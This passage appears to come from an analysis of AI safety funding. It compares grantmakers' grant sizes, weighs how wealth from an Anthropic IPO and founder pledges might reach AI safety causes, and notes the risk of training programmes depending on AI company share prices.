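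Small projects can apply to funders that make smaller grants than Coefficient. Manifund, which lets individual grantmakers make their own decisions, made 234 grants totaling $6 million in 2025, an average of about $26,000. Coefficient listed 226 grants, averaging nearly $1.8 million. A project of RAISE's size would probably do better applying to Manifund or for one of BlueDot's fast grants. The Long-Term Future Fund also still makes grants of this size, but it is in transition and payments may be late.

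### What the Anthropic money could change

Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 could bring in many new donors. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees will be rich enough to make large donations, and Anthropic matches some employee donations at up to three to one.

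This money is for every kind of cause, and little of it will arrive soon. Many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders can withdraw their pledge, and its value depends on the share price (Canelakes 2026, *'Voluntary, revocable'*). In September, before Anthropic's flotation, Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projected that AI wealth would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI went public. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would come to $400 million a year, as much as Coefficient's listed grants in 2025.

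New donors won't necessarily bring in new people to decide what gets funded. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes how Coefficient reorganised in November 2025 into separate funds that outside donors can join, including one for AI safety. An Anthropic engineer with $20 million to give and no time to study the field could sensibly use that fund, but the same few dozen grantmakers would still decide where the money went. Donors who wanted to widen the range of views could instead hire their own staff, or give small budgets to several people who disagree with one another.

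Training programmes would also become more dependent on the AI companies' success. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) makes this point about Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient and helped investigate OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in. Independent scrutiny of the companies would depend on their share prices. The effect on training could be worse, because a crash might cut the number of fellowships just as the companies stopped hiring past fellows. Programmes could protect themselves by saving a year or two of expenses while money is plentiful, and donors could help by giving cash rather than promises of shares.
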